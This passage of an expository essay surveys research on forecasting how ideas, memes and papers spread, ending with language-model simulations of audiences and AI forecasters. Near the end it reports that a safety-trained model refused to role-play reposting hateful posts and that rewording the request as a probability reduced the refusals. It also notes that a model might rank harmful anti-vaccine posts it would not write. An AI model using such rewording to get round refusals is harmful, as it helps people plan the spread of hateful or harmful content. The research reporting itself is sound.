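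Popper also argued that past trends may stop when conditions change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but society is neither isolated nor repetitive. A detector trained on the rumours of 2024 will be weakest on kinds of ideas that were not spreading then. Political forecasters have had the same problem. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a leading statistical model of political instability and found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies that had seemed stable, explained only part of the decline. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

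### Ideas that people hide

Another obstacle is that an idea can already be widespread while everyone who holds it keeps quiet. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification, meaning that people publicly support a government they privately want to replace.

In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public based on the reward or punishment for taking that side, which depends on how many others are on it, and on the discomfort of pretending to agree. When almost nobody opposes the government openly, most critics stay silent. If they come to expect more open opposition, the boldest join in, which encourages the slightly less bold to follow, and so on.

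Two countries can therefore look equally calm but differ greatly in their potential for revolution. Kuran describes a case where nobody openly opposes the government, and would-be opponents fall silent again unless people expect at least 50% of the public to join them. Past that point, support for the opposition grows to 80%. In another case, also with no open opposition, everyone eventually joins once people expect just over 20% to do so. Kuran measures a country's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible shift minus the size of the push needed to start it. This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first country and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second, but a program that counts critical posts would find none in either.

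Even full knowledge of people's private views might not be enough to predict what spreads. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, one will join if one other person is rioting, one if two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needs one other is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first rioter acts and nobody follows, although the average willingness to riot has hardly changed.

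Kuran's evidence is that well-informed people failed to foresee three major revolutions, including those in Iran and Russia. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the Tsar fell within weeks. Once a revolution succeeds, people reveal the grievances they had been hiding, and historians can easily explain it as inevitable.

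However, Kuran set out to explain revolutions that surprised everyone, so he chose examples of that kind. His examples show that such surprises happen, but not how often, and he notes that other conflicts build up gradually and openly. The sociologist Randall Collins, by contrast, thinks people can predict upheavals if they have a good theory and accurate data, and he cites his own forecast of the end of the Soviet Union.

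Statistical forecasts have a mixed record. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) used models of countries' political and economic conditions to forecast major nonviolent uprisings in 2011 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings and their aftermath. They got uneven results and concluded that people's choices may matter more than the conditions they live in.

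Chance can also make crowds more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko simulated Granovetter's crowds but let people occasionally act against their usual rule. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because somebody usually acted early and filled the gap that would have stopped the riot. But the same randomness can start a movement in a group where nobody is willing to go first, which they suggest may help explain surprises such as the Arab uprisings. Outside a simulation, an observer would still have to learn how willing each person is to join.

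A modern state has sources of information that the Shah lacked. It may be able to read private messages and search histories, where people are more candid than in public, and posts on Chinese social media can warn of a protest shortly before it happens. This weakens Kuran's argument, but people who suspect that the state reads their messages can hide their views there too, and a state can know that many citizens are angry without knowing when they will start to believe that others will join them.

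People in democracies don't always say what they prefer either. *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) cites the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump as examples of developments that were hard to anticipate partly for this reason. In democracies, the pressure to hide preferences comes mainly from other people's disapproval, so opinion polls and secret ballots reveal more than they would under a dictatorship.

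Repression also reduces the information available to a government. In Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, Kuran applied the theory to the Arab uprisings and argued that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression stops people from speaking openly. If a government punishes every critical post, its critics learn to stop posting, and its early-warning system has less to detect. The Chinese contractors that Ong describes let some online discussion continue, and whatever their reasons, this preserves some of the information a warning system needs.

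## How long ideas last

*Kony 2012*, a half-hour film about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, got about 100 million views in its first week in March 2012, but interest soon faded. Its makers asked supporters to cover their cities in posters on the night of 20 April, and few people turned out. By contrast, citations to the work of the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi rose sharply four decades after publication, when other researchers began to study networks in earnest (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013, *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*).

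Control over what a society believes depends on how long people keep their beliefs, because believers accumulate. The number of people who hold a belief settles at the number who adopt it each day multiplied by the average number of days they keep it. If 10,000 people a day come to believe a rumour and drop it after a week, it will have 70,000 believers. If 100 people a day take up a conviction and keep it for 20 years, it will end up with 730,000. Counting only new believers would make the rumour seem a hundred times as important as the conviction.

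Researchers know much less about how long ideas last than about how far they spread. *Do Cascades Recur?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2016) described the long-term behaviour of online cascades as "largely unexplored", and itself covered only one year. Long, dated records exist mainly for science, patents, law and parliamentary speeches. Opinion polls have tracked some beliefs for decades, but only those that pollsters asked about, and seldom from when an idea first appeared. Most long-run studies measure attention, such as citations, plays or page views. Attention can fall while people still hold a belief, because they rarely look up what they take for granted.

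### Fading in two phases

Attention to a song, film or discovery usually falls fast at first and slowly afterwards. One explanation is that two kinds of memory sustain it. Communicative memory consists of people talking about the thing, which dies down quickly. Cultural memory lasts longer because it is held in records such as books, archives and references in later work.

*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) sets out a model of this process. Attention starts at N, all of it talk. Talk disappears at a rate p per year, and also turns into records at a rate r. Records fade at a rate q. If u is the attention that comes from talk and v the attention that comes from records, then

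du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

and the total after t years, S = u + v, is

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

Suppose N is 100, p is 0.45, r is 0.05 and q is 0.02. Attention falls to 43 after two years, 17 after five, 9 after ten and 7 after twenty. A forecaster who assumed that attention would keep falling at the same percentage rate as in the first two years would expect 1.5 after ten years instead of 9.

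If nobody makes any records, r is 0. Attention after two years is then 41, close to the 43 with records, but after twenty years almost none is left. In this model, therefore, early attention is a poor guide to whether an idea will last. That depends on whether people write it down, teach it or build on it.

*A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) notes that this curve of two exponentials fits a wide range of yearly data, including citations to papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and biographies. In those data, records overtook talk as the main source of attention after about five or six years for songs and 20 to 30 years for famous athletes. The data include only songs that entered the American charts, so they leave out the many that got little attention.

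The curve also describes the average of many comparable items. *The rising of collective forgetting* treats the fading of any single item as random, like the decay of an atom, and states that nobody can predict when a particular item will be remembered.

According to *A two-phase model of collective memory decay*, daily attention needs a different curve because the yearly curve describes change on a historical scale. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 public figures for 400 days after their deaths. It modelled the burst of attention as a power law, at^(−b), on top of a constant baseline. With the fitted values of b, 1.34 for news and 1.54 for Twitter, the burst had shrunk by the tenth day to about 5% of its first-day size in the news and about 3% on Twitter. It fell below the baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.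 On average, these people had built up the lasting part of the attention while they were alive.

### Memes that come back

An item can almost vanish and then return, which a smooth curve doesn't show. Cheng and colleagues started with the 200,000 most shared public images uploaded to Facebook in March 2014 and kept those with text on them. They grouped near-identical copies as one meme and counted each meme's shares during 2014, about 5.2 billion in all. They classed a meme as recurring if its daily shares had at least two clear peaks with a deep dip between them.

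Of these popular memes, 59% recurred. Among those that first appeared in 2014, so that the researchers could observe their initial burst, 40% did. About a third of popular videos also recurred. A meme's first two bursts were a month apart on average, and a meme that had recurred once had a 60% chance of recurring again.

Moderately popular memes, with around 100,000 shares in their first burst, returned most often. Cheng and colleagues explain that a weak meme never spreads far, while a very strong one quickly reaches most of the people who might share it, leaving few for a second round. They tested this in a simulation on the real friendship network of 1.4 million users in one country. When they made everyone susceptible again after a very large first burst, the average number of bursts rose from one to two.

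If that explanation is right, a censor who cuts short an item's first burst of sharing leaves more people who have not seen it and can still pass it on when somebody uploads a new copy months later. Cheng and colleagues did not study suppression, and a platform could prevent a second burst by blocking every copy. But a censor who stops watching after a quiet week could miss the item's return.

They also tried to predict recurrence from the first burst alone. Their classifier was right 82% of the time about whether a meme would return, compared with 50% for guessing. The best clue was that the shares were divided among many small copies instead of one large one. The classifier was right 72% of the time about whether the second burst would be relatively large or small, but only 56% of the time about whether the gap between bursts would be longer than two weeks. The researchers trained and tested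 on random splits of the same year's memes, which may have inflated these scores.

False alarms are less of a problem when forecasting whether a popular meme will recur than when searching for the few claims that will matter, because so many popular memes recur. But the timing is nearly unpredictable, so an actor who wants to act on the forecast has to keep watching for months. The timing is easier to predict in a few cases, such as a meme about changing the clocks, which surged on the two dates in the year when people had to change them.

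### Ideas that need several contacts

Sharing a funny picture takes little thought, and people may do it after seeing the picture once. Joining a banned movement or publicly changing sides on a contested question is riskier, and people may wait until several others they know have done it. Researchers call this *complex contagion*. In *simple contagion*, every contact has the same independent chance of passing the idea on, as with a cold.

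The distinction changes which early signals matter. Suppose ten people have adopted an idea, and each has ten contacts who have not. These 100 links may lead to 100 different people, or to the same 25 people, who each know four adopters. The table shows how many new adopters to expect from these links.

| How the idea spreads | 100 people with one adopter contact each | 25 people with four adopter contacts each |
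|---|---|---|
| Each contact has an independent 5% chance of passing it on | 5 | 4.6 |
| Everyone adopts once two contacts have, and nobody does before | 0 | 25 |

An analyst who knows only that ten people have adopted the idea, and how quickly, cannot tell whether it is about to die or spread throughout a community. The analyst can tell by looking at the connections among the adopters and their contacts. When an idea is difficult or risky to adopt, a slow start inside a close-knit group may be a stronger sign of growth than a fast start among strangers. In the studies of photos, songs and links, however, the speed of the first shares was the best signal.

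An experiment published in 2010 suggests that hearing about an idea from several people may help it last as well as spread. The sociologist Damon Centola assigned 1,528 volunteers to anonymous "health buddies" in an online community. Some were in clustered networks, where a person's buddies were often each other's buddies, and others were in random networks, where they mostly were not. Everyone within a trial had the same number of buddies. When someone joined a health forum, their buddies got a message about it. About 54% of people in the clustered networks joined, against 38% in the random ones, and the forum spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. People who had received several messages were also more likely to return to the forum.

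These networks were small, and registering for a forum takes little effort. Clustering also limits reach, because a link to someone who already has three adopter contacts doesn't carry the idea anywhere new. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. Too much of either can stall an idea, leaving it confined to one group or thinly scattered across many.

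Evidence from political hashtags supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the field, reports a study of Nigeria in which political hashtags typically began with a densely connected group of instigators, about 20% of the eventual users. Almost 60% of late adopters had at least two friends who were already using the hashtag. The review attributes this to the greater social risk of using such hashtags in countries where governments and extremist groups may be watching. Hashtags from the mass media did not follow this pattern. On Facebook, people who adopted the equals-sign profile picture, a symbol of support for same-sex marriage, had first seen it from eight friends on average.

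These figures don't prove that people needed several contacts. Someone who decided after seeing one friend's new picture but took a week to act would have seen it from several others by then. *Multiple spreaders affect the indirect influence on Twitter* (2012) summarises another finding, that the chance of adopting a political hashtag rises with the number of contacts who use it and then levels off. But simple contagion also produces a curve of that shape. If each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the hashtag, the probability of adoption is 10% after one contact, 19% after two and 27% after three, and it flattens as it approaches 100%. Complex contagion requires the second or third contact to add more to that probability than the one before.

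People also tend to befriend others like themselves, so friends may adopt the same hashtag independently. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) reduced this problem by using a network of Twitter bots to introduce hashtags that nobody had used before, all at the same time, to real users who followed one or more of the bots. The results supported complex contagion. *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), which tested celebrity tweets about vaccination in Indonesia, found that repeated exposure helped at first but added less and less.

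A system that ranks ideas by early speed, as most of the successful ones do, is therefore poorly suited to finding the ideas that worry a government most. These ideas may grow slowly enough to give the government more time to act, but they may also grow in private groups, where outsiders cannot see who knows whom.

### Predicting fifty years of citations

Scientific papers offer the best test of whether anyone can forecast lasting influence, because each new paper lists the older ones it relies on and the records go back more than a century. Wang and colleagues used 463,348 papers from the Physical Review journals, dating from 1893 to 2010. They assumed that a paper's chance of getting another citation depends on how many it already has, how much its novelty has faded and how important other researchers think it is. These assumptions lead to a formula for the number of citations after t years:

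c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here m is the average length of a reference list, set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. λ is the paper's relative importance, μ governs how soon most of its citations arrive, and σ governs how slowly they tail off. Because Φ eventually reaches 1, the final total is 30 × (e^λ − 1), which doesn't depend on μ or σ. A paper with a λ of 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and one with a λ of 3 ends up with about 573.

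The model can forecast a paper's citations by estimating λ, μ and σ from the paper's first years. With five years of data on papers from the 1960s, the predicted range contained the actual citation count 30 years after publication for 93.5% of them. That is good calibration, because the range extends two standard deviations either side of the most likely count, which would cover about 95% of outcomes in a normal distribution. But a range can be right because it is wide. The final total is also very sensitive to λ, as the average size of a cascade is to R when R is close to 1. Estimating λ as 3.5 when its true value is 3 raises the forecast by 68%, from 573 citations to 963.

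Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, tried to replicate the result and found that the model assigned absurd values to 14.75% of papers, including a λ above 10, which would mean more than 600,000 citations. They concluded that using a paper's early citation count as the forecast would work better. The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* that the large errors came from overfitting, which happens when a flexible formula follows the noise in a few data points. They argued that standard techniques prevent this, and that even without them their model beat the early citation count.

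A later test with a different design suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) tracked 50 years of citations to 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968. They sorted the papers into four groups by when their citations came and fitted several models to the first ten years. For the 36% of papers that got most of their citations almost immediately, the best forecast was that they would get no more after year ten. For the other groups, the 2013 model did best.

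The model did worst on a group of 374 papers that made up 8% of the total but nearly half of the most cited tenth. After two years, these papers had received only 7% of their eventual citations, and their counts looked no different from those of other papers. About 60% of them ended up in the most cited tenth. The model's forecasts for the group were off by about 40% on average. Reia and Fontanari conclude that early citations are a poor guide to the long-term standing of highly cited papers. Their sample also left out any paper with fewer than ten citations in its first five years, so it could not include true late bloomers. The formula also cannot predict outside events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the return of older work on superconductivity after a discovery in the 1980s revived the field, as well as the late success of Erdős and Rényi's work.

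### Language models as judges of papers

Newer systems use the paper itself, so they can make a forecast on the day it appears. *LLM4Impact* (2026) uses a language model to predict a paper's citation count one to five years later from its title, abstract, authors and references. On one of its test sets, the typical error in the logarithm of the count grew from 0.68 in the first year to 0.92 in the fifth. If these are natural logarithms, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 2 in the first year and 2.5 in the fifth. The error was still growing at five years, which is a short time in science.

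Language models may still do better than human referees, who also have to judge a paper before anyone has used it. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on citation counts and tested it on 2,365 AI papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking by citations. On the 1,000 most cited of these papers, the correlation was 0.78, against 0.49 for the original reviewers' ratings. However, the researchers selected those 1,000 using citation counts that a forecaster wouldn't have.

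The model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) predicts which of two papers from the same field and period will get more citations, so it can't rely on topic or age. In one example it correctly chose a paper on the grounds that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant longer than methods for generating data. Naming influential papers before the outcome is known is a harder test. MIT Media Lab's *Using machine learning to predict high impact research* describes a forecast of this kind from DELPHI, a system that tracks the early spread of papers. Its developers picked out papers on subjects such as DNA nanorobots for treating cancer and expected them to be influential by 2023.

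### Ideas ahead of their time

Speeches and court rulings have no reference lists showing where a way of thinking came from, though rulings do cite earlier cases. *A deep-learning model of prescient ideas* (Vicinanza, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2023) used wording instead. It applied BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, to 5 million speeches in the US Congress since 1961, 4.2 million court decisions from 50 years and 108,000 calls in which companies discussed their results with investors. A sentence counted as prescient if it was hard to predict from the language of its own time but easier to predict from the language of later years. The second condition excludes sentences that are merely novel, such as gibberish.

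In all three fields, prescient ideas came disproportionately from the margins. Simmons (2024), in *To Discover Breakthrough Ideas, Look to the Outsiders*, reports that highly prescient rulings were 22 times more likely to come from state appeals courts than from the US Supreme Court. Prescient business ideas were eight times more likely to come from the smallest companies than from the largest. In Congress, the method identified Newt Gingrich, whose combative partisanship was unusual in the late 1980s, and John Stennis, a senator who opposed every civil rights bill of the 1960s. Stennis argued that policy should not be based on race, as campaigners against affirmative action later did.

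The method can identify a prescient text only after later texts exist, so it cannot forecast anything by itself. A forecaster could use the finding about where such ideas start, but if prescient ideas are rare even at small companies, most ideas flagged this way would not prove prescient. The measure also cannot distinguish foresight from the power to spread an idea. Gingrich's style, for example, may have become normal partly because he became Speaker of the House and was in a position to spread it.

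Other work also suggests that outsiders matter. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* found that unexpected papers and patents tend to have outsized influence, and that they most often come from people in one field who publish a solution for readers in a distant one. The review *Transformation starts at the periphery of networks where pushback is less* cites a controversial innovation that survived in the Argentinian branch of the chemical company BASF because headquarters did not fully understand what the branch was doing. But the review relies mostly on case studies and notes that quantitative research on the question is difficult.

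Surprise, unlike prescience, can be measured on the day a text appears. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used five language models to calculate how improbable the abstracts of more than two million papers were. The papers all came out after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. In the natural and social sciences, the most surprising papers were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals, and they got fewer citations at first. In the arts and humanities the pattern reversed, and the least surprising work did best.

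Most of these papers date from after March 2023, so their lasting influence is not yet known. Zhang and Evans infer it from signs such as the journal and the range of fields that cite a paper. They accept that surprise alone does not predict success. On their scale of surprise, ordinary research papers averaged 9.15 and papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25. Retracted papers averaged nearly as much, at 12.09.

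## Simulating the public with AI

These forecasting systems learn from records of how earlier posts, memes and papers spread. Some people hope to overcome the limits of those records by building an artificial audience. Language models play thousands of people who read a message, react to it and pass it to each other, and the operator tries several versions on them before releasing one. Planners at US Special Operations Command wanted models of entire societies for this kind of testing.

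How well a simulated public works depends on what the operator wants to know. An artificial audience might reproduce the average answer to a survey question without matching what any one person would do. It might also match people's opinions without showing how far a post will spread.

### Building an artificial audience

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the online reaction to a November 2025 leak involving the reviewers for ICLR, an AI conference. It used posts from Weibo, Twitter and RedNote, a Chinese social network. The method has five steps.

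1. They collect each user's biography, past posts and list of followed accounts. A language model condenses the posts into a summary and a set of interests, which become the profile of one simulated person, or agent.
2. They build a feed for each agent from followed accounts, replies and recommendations. The platforms' real recommendation algorithms are secret, so a language model replaces them and ranks posts by how well they fit the agent's interests.
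3. They insert the first posts about the event and divide the period into eight rounds, which start short and get longer. In each round, agents whose real counterparts were more active are more likely to be online.
4. For each agent online, the language model receives the profile, some memories and the feed. It decides whether the agent ignores a post, shares it or comments on it, and writes the comment. Other agents can see the result in later rounds.
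5. They count the shares and comments, then repeat the whole run to see how much the total varies.

The profiles make the agents' comments more varied. On Weibo, only 37% of the three-word sequences in the agents' comments were distinct without profiles, compared with 75% with them and nearly 100% in real comments. The agents were also too agreeable. In one example from RedNote, most simulated comments were supportive or neutral, and some of the opposing views real users expressed were missing.

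Large simulations take a lot of computation. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) notes that a full simulation needs a call to the language model for every pairing of a user and an item. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation, in which language models play a few key users and simple rules control everyone else.

### Surveys and experiments

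Language models are best at predicting averages. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), a model correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economics experiments, but did worse on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from published work, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

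In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar of Harvard and colleagues had GPT-4 play the respondents in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was often good at ranking messages by how well they worked, but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

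Predicting which message works on which group is harder. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as who receives the message. Tailoring messages to different audiences requires predicting these interactions.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the strictest test of whether a model can predict results it has not seen. Vivalt gave several models the plans that researchers had registered before running their trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The results first became public in 2026, after each model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The table covers the 21 papers released since May 2026. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations,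 a unit based on how much people differ from each other.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect in any trial | 0.0400 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its squared error was 39% smaller than the error from guessing the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, which measure effects imprecisely because they have a limited number of participants. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the reduction was 55%. The real effects also fell within the models' stated ranges about as often as they should.

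About half of the possible questions were dropped because the published result did not match the plan closely enough, and a few papers account for much of the error. The trials also measured an intervention's effect on its participants, not what the participants passed on to others. The models read the plan and forecast the result as an expert would, rather than simulating participants. In the earlier test on Upworthy headlines, a model did worse when it simulated a panel of invented readers than when it simulated a single generic reader.

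An operator with a new message has no real result to compare the simulation with, so the usual check is whether the simulated answers look like those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found this check unreliable. Three small language models answered for 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate messages and exercises in 62 countries. On scales from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as accurate as simple regressions on the same data (23 to 24). But their estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

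The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with what they did. Among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and as high as 0.75 with another. Sharing a post is also an action, so a simulation that exaggerates the link between agreeing and acting may overstate how many people will share a message they like.

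These were weak models by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Training on real answers also helps. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, this improved their best model's match with the distribution of real answers by 36%.

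### Single people

Language models that imitate particular individuals do much worse. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that receive a large amount of information about one real person and then answer in that person's place. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their humans, so they explained about 4% of the variance. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information. Memorisation is unlikely to have helped, since training data rarely includes a private individual's survey answers.

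A more encouraging figure, 85%, comes from a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The score is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a twin that is right 68% of the time scores 85%. The score also includes questions that a twin could get right just by giving the most common answer, and other researchers cannot check it because the data are not public.

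Errors in simulating individuals partly cancel out when averaged over thousands of people. They matter more in a cascade, where a few early sharers can decide what everyone else sees.

### Real cascades

Liu and colleagues report the most impressive results for whole cascades. They tested two language models, and with the one that did better on average, the simulated number of reposts, comments and replies was within 5% of the real total on all three platforms. Several conventional cascade models were off by more than 80% on RedNote. Both language models came out in 2024, so they could not have learned about the event in training.

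But the agents represented people who had taken part in the real event, so the simulation started with a list of who would join in, which is most of what a forecaster wants to know. Simply guessing that each user on that list would act exactly once would have missed the total by only 14% on Weibo, 17% on RedNote and 36% on Twitter. Liu and colleagues also tested the simulation on only one event, and they set the chance that an agent sees a post from an account it follows at 100% on the two Chinese sites and 5.5% on Twitter, which suggests that they adjusted the simulation to each platform.

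Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, could not reproduce the size of a repost cascade, even though the simulation included only the people who had really taken part. The study covered three hateful posts and one harmless one from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Even if everyone in the simulation had reposted whatever the accounts they followed reposted, the three hateful cascades would have reached only 8 to 24% of their real size. Most of the real reposters had probably found the posts through Bluesky's feeds, which the simulation left out.

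Huang therefore compared the shape of the cascades and the kinds of people in them. On each of four measures, a simple rule or a stripped-down version of the simulation had a smaller error than the full simulation. The full simulation's advantage was that it responded to content, so hostile users dominated the simulated spread of the hateful posts but not of the harmless one. Huang calls such simulations "a hypothesis-generating tool".

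Safety training caused another problem. When Huang asked the model to play a user and decide whether to repost, it often refused to share hateful posts. Simulated sharing of those posts was between 0 and 5%, against 92% for the harmless post. Asking instead for the probability that such a user would repost reduced the refusals. An operator using a safety-trained model may therefore underestimate how far a hateful rumour will spread.

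Other studies check whether a simulated platform resembles a real one overall. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), simulated posts on X got 8.88 direct replies on average, close to the 8.20 of real ones. But the simulation understated how concentrated views were, with the top tenth of posts receiving 82.5% of them, compared with 98.1% in reality. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated forum with 30 separate months of activity on Voat, a defunct rival of Reddit. The numbers of users and new posts matched, but the simulated threads were longer and more toxic.

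An operator would use a simulation to predict the effect of a change, but few researchers have tested whether simulations do this correctly. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) is designed to test this by changing what simulated users see in their feeds and comparing the effect with the one measured in a field experiment on people.

### AI forecasters against skilled humans

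An operator could also skip the simulation and ask an AI system directly what will happen. On ordinary questions about politics, economics and conflict, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The models cannot have memorised the answers because they make their forecasts before the events happen, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

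Good Judgment, the company that represents superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged this and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

A recent contest between human forecasters and bots supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four highest-ranked individuals in the 2026 contest were still human.

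The speed of this change surprised some experts, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because a model can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasts.

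Someone planning to influence how an idea spreads needs a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if they act and if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, though they expected gradual improvement. Good scores on forecasting elections and prices also do not show that a system can predict how far a particular post will spread.

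### What a perfect simulation could show

Suppose someone built a perfect simulation, in which the agents behaved as real people would, including the accidents of who logs in first. Each run would be another possible history, like one of the worlds in the Music Lab. The earlier formula for the share of chance gives the limit on how well such a simulation could predict what actually happens. In that section's example, where idea A gets 0 or 20 shares and idea B gets 10 or 50, even a perfect simulation could reach an R² of only 0.29.

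A single run would be a poor forecast, because chance affects the run and the real outcome independently. If the simulation gives 20 shares for A, the real result will still be 0 half the time. The average squared error of one run is twice the variance due to chance, and averaging n runs reduces it to (1 + 1/n) times that variance. In the example, chance accounts for an average of 250 of the total variance of 350.

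| Forecast from the perfect simulation | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 500 | −0.43 |
| Average of 3 runs | 333 | 0.05 |
| Average of 10 runs | 275 | 0.21 |
| Average of unlimited runs | 250 | 0.29 |

One run of a flawless simulation would therefore be a worse forecast than guessing the overall average for every idea. This is a practical problem because many studies of simulated audiences rely on single runs.

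With enough runs, the operator would learn that B is more appealing than A, and that B can end up at either 10 or 50. Both facts could be very valuable for a new idea with no record. But no number of runs would show which outcome will happen. The operator could learn more by releasing the idea, watching the first shares and restarting the simulation from there. That forecast would rely on early spread, so it would leave less time to act.

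Simulations also get the range of outcomes wrong. In the repeat of the Music Lab with AI agents, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far recommendation counts shifted a world's choices from those of agents who saw no counts. The shift was about nine times as large as among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted by popularity. An operator who relied on that range would overestimate how much early luck matters. Adding more copies of the same model would not help, because they share its errors.

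*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to avoid most of the computation in a full simulation. The researchers measured how likely a single agent was to share a post, depending on how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. They could then calculate whether a cascade would spread through a whole network of such agents. The method predicts what language models will do, so it can forecast human behaviour only if the agents respond to each other as people do.

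### Planning over many ideas

One reply is that a campaign with hundreds of messages can rely on the average result, as Bakshy and colleagues advised marketers to do. In the example, choosing ideas like B instead of picking at random would raise the average from 20 shares to 30, and the gain would be fairly reliable over many independent messages.

The reply is right about campaigns that can choose among their own messages, since they don't need an accurate estimate of each effect. GPT-4 predicted effects twice as large as the real ones, but it could still pick the better message. This also works for harmful messages. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most effective ones from a list.

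Errors in the predicted range of outcomes matter more when the goal is one big success. If a simulation estimates that each message has a 2% chance of spreading widely, independently of the others, a campaign needs about 150 messages for a 95% chance of at least one hit. If the real chance is 1%, 150 messages give only a 78% chance, and the campaign needs about 300 to reach 95%. Estimating such small chances also takes many runs, and simulations that understate how much further the biggest posts spread than the rest are likely to get them wrong.

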